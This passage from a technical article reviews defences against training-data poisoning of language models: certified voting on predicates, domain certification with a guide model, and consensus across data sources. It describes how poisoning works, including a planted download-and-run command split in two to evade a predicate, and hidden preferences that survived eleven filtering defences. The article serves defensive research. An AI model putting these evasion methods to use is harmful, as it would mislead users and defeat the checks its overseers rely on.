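A refusal or toxicity predicate passes the planted command. A predicate on the tool's name also passes it, because the agent is using the terminal it is supposed to use. The defender could write an exact predicate for commands that download and run a script in one line. This would catch the planted command, but an attacker who expected it could use two commands, one to save the file and one to run it.

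Poison like this could plausibly enter training data through web pages where the public can post. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can inject it this way at scale, and they develop a method to estimate how much of it survives the crawling and filtering that produce a training set.

### Preferences that no single answer reveals

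For some attacks, there may be no harmful answer to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer a large set of everyday prompts concisely. They then removed every answer that referred to the subject or that a judge thought favoured it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one answer to the prompt "Explain what an API is" was "A software intermediary."

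Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. When the subject was Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him in 96% of answers to questions about its favourite, Llama-3.1-8B in 74% and Gemma-4-12B in 6%. All three named him in 0% of answers after training on answers from a model without the hidden instruction. In the main experiments, none of eleven defences that screened or rewrote the training data reliably stopped the attack. One defence used a judge that was given the target and the method, and another had a different model paraphrase every answer.

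"The United Kingdom" is a good answer to a question about a favourite country. The harm is in how often the model gives it, and a predicate on one answer cannot express a frequency. A defender could certify the predicate "names the United Kingdom" for a particular prompt, but only if they already knew the target. Differential privacy doesn't require knowing the target, because it limits how much any one training example can change the whole distribution of outputs, whatever the harm.

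Splitting the data into shards by hashing may not weaken this attack either, because every shard keeps about the same share of poisoned answers. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the share mattered more than the number.

### Adding more predicates

A defender can respond by checking more properties. If the defender takes separate votes on refusal, toxicity, brand names and false claims, an attacker who makes no more changes than the smallest of their radii allows cannot reverse any of the verdicts. Combining these guarantees adds no chance of error, because each is certain. With randomized smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and these chances can add up.

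But each vote concerns a different majority. Suppose 21 base models answer a health question, and the defender wants an answer that addresses the question, names no brand and makes no false claim:

| Base models | Addresses the question | Names no brand | Makes no false claim | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7 models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7 models | No | Yes | Yes | No |
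| Vote (yes to no) | 14 to 7 | 14 to 7 | 14 to 7 | 0 to 21 |
| Certified radius | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Each property has a two-to-one majority, and no three changes to the training data can alter any of the results. But no model has written an answer with all three properties, so the defender has nothing suitable to release. Three models are enough to produce this problem if their answers have the patterns (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), where 1 means the answer has the property. With only two properties, at least one answer must have both, because any two majorities of the same models overlap.

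Referendums have the same problem. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show that when people vote yes or no on three propositions, the winning combination can be the one that the fewest voters chose. They also give a real case from California in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

The defender can fix this by holding a single vote on whether an answer has all the properties. The combined check is also a yes/no function of the answer, so Levine and Feizi's theorem still applies. In the example, the vote is 21 to 0 that the answer lacks at least one of them, with a radius of 10, so the defender knows to show a fixed message instead.

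This repair usually costs some margin, because an answer fails if it lacks any one property. Let v₁ to v_r be the votes for r properties among S models. At most S − v₁ answers lack the first property, at most S − v₂ lack the second, and so on, so the number with all r is at least

S − [(S − v₁) + (S − v₂) + … + (S − v_r)].

The minimum occurs when no answer fails more than one check. Suppose there are 500 models and each property has 480 votes:

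| Properties | Answers certain to have all of them | Radius in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 229 |
| 3 | 440 | 189 |
| 6 | 380 | 129 |
| 12 | 260 | 9 |
| 13 | 240 | No majority guaranteed |

If the same 20 models fail every check, the radius stays at 229 however many properties there are. The defender can count the actual answers, so the table is mainly useful for planning. These results and the repair follow from the two-label certificate.

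A longer list also gives the classifiers more chances to reject a good answer, and no list can be complete. An attacker who knows that the defender checks for Tesla can promote another carmaker, or describe the company without naming it. Checking for the word "immigration" raises a different problem, because an answer to a question about visas may need to use it. For such subjects, the predicate has to test whether the mention belongs in the answer, which is much harder than searching for a word.

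### Naming what is allowed

A defender whose system has a narrow purpose can describe the permitted answers instead. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as health. Its certificate limits the probability that the chatbot gives any particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt.

The method, called VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes the answers. A much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, estimates how likely each answer would be as a piece of text in that domain. G never reads the user's prompt, so a jailbreak prompt cannot influence it directly. VALID works as follows:

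1. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. VALID divides the probability that L gave the answer, L(y|x), by the probability that G gives it, G(y).
3. If the result is at most 2^(cN), where N is the length of the answer in tokens and c is a threshold, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all. If every attempt fails, VALID declines to answer.

For the combined system M, this gives the bound

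M(y|x) ≤ 2^(cN) · T · G(y)  for every prompt x.

Only answers that pass the test can appear. Any such answer y satisfies L(y|x) ≤ 2^(cN) · G(y), so its probability of appearing is at most 2^(cN) · G(y) in any one round and at most T · 2^(cN) · G(y) over T rounds.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with an on-topic sentence and an off-topic one. L gives both a probability of 0.1 per token, while G gives the on-topic sentence 0.05 per token and the off-topic one 0.01. With c = 2, L's probability may be up to four times G's for each token, so the on-topic sentence passes with a ratio of 2 and the off-topic one fails with a ratio of 10. If the off-topic sentence has ten tokens and T is 1, no prompt can make the system produce it with a probability above 0.04^10, about one in 100 trillion.

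In the medical experiment, L was Llama-3-8B and G had 184 million parameters. With the threshold set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts had a bound below one in ten billion. Stricter guarantees meant fewer useful answers. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic test text had to have a bound of at most one in 100,000, and to 47.7% when the limit was one in ten billion.

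The bound applies to each text separately. An off-topic answer can take a million forms, and if each has a probability of one in ten billion, their combined probability is one in ten thousand. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can add up the bounds over all forbidden texts, so they report the worst case in a finite test set.

Unlike the vote, this certificate addresses an attacker who chooses the prompt and leaves the training data alone. But the theorem places no condition on L, so the bound holds even if an attacker has poisoned all of L's training data, provided the guide, G, stays clean. Emde and colleagues do not present this as a poisoning defence, but it follows from their proof. In the medical experiment, however, they also trained G on answers written by L, so a poisoned L could have poisoned G.

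How much this helps depends on how far the planted text is from the chatbot's topic. A health chatbot's guide would probably give a sudden recommendation of a Tesla a very low probability, even though nobody had put Tesla on a list, but a car dealer's guide would not. False medical claims are the hardest case because they are on topic. Emde and colleagues warn that a small guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as a true and a false statement about a vaccine. The probability the guide assigns to an answer also does not depend on the question, so a tax chatbot's guide would accept "Once a year" both as a sensible answer about filing taxes and as terrible advice about showering.

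For an agent, the defender can often list the permitted actions exactly. Hu and colleagues recommend allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and running the agent with few privileges. A list of approved commands blocks the planted download whether it takes one step or two, unless an approved command can itself run arbitrary code.

### Agreement without a named harm

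Another approach, *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026), assumes that the defender buys training data for the same task from several sources. The sources should all teach the intended skill but have different unwanted effects. The defender trains one model per source and keeps only what the models agree on, without having to describe either the forbidden or the permitted answers.

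Their base-relative rule compares each trained model with the starting model, one token at a time. If every trained model has raised a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase. If every one has lowered it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. Otherwise it keeps the starting model's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives "Tesla" a probability of 1% at some point in an answer. If three trained models raise this to 40% and the fourth leaves it at 1%, the rule keeps it at 1% before rescaling. The rule works without anyone knowing that Tesla is the problem. The researchers then train a new model on answers generated this way, so users need only one model.

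In one test, all four training sets taught a model to recognise what a user wants, and up to three of them also contained bad medical advice. The final models identified the user's intent correctly 86.4% to 87.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the starting model. They gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5.0% of answers to medical questions.

Requiring unanimity can also remove things the defender wants. When three of four sources taught models to end each answer with a joke, a unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while a rule that required three models to agree produced 104. But the three-model rule was less safe in the medical test. It gave 1 bad answer out of 80 when one model was trained on bad advice, 13 when two were, and 36 when three were.

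These results are experimental and carry no certified radius. Partition voting on a predicate would give one, but Narang and colleagues object that a limit on the number of poisoned examples does not fit this threat, since a dishonest source can corrupt everything it supplies. Assigning examples to shards by hash would spread that source's data over every shard. A defender who instead made each source its own shard could measure the radius in dishonest sources, as with dishonest annotators. With four sources, however, even a unanimous vote would certify against only one dishonest source. No form of agreement among sources helps if they all share the same fault or if one attacker poses as several of them.

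### When one narrow predicate is enough

In many deployments, one failure matters far more than the rest. An agent that pays invoices could send money to a stranger, and an assistant that suggests drug doses could exceed the safe maximum. A clumsy or even slightly promotional explanation would do little damage by comparison. In such deployments, a certificate for one property covers most of the harm the defender is worried about.

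A narrow predicate also tends to produce a better certificate than a broad one such as "harmful". If a program can check the property exactly, such as by comparing a dose with a limit, the defender doesn't need to subtract misread votes or protect a judge from poisoning. Clean models are more likely to agree on such a property than on a vague one, which widens the margin.

The defender must define the property by the damage rather than by one known attack. "Sends money to an account outside the address book" covers any stranger's account, while "sends money to this account" covers only one. The bushfire story is a warning because the number was its easiest detail to check but was not what misled people.

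Limiting the text an attacker can control also helps. If the dosing assistant must state its reasons, a poisoned model can write anything in them that the predicate allows. If the model instead answers only whether a dose is within the limit, and the system shows a fixed message for each answer, the verdict determines the whole output. Certifying the verdict then leaves the attacker no other text to control, but the assistant can give only two messages.
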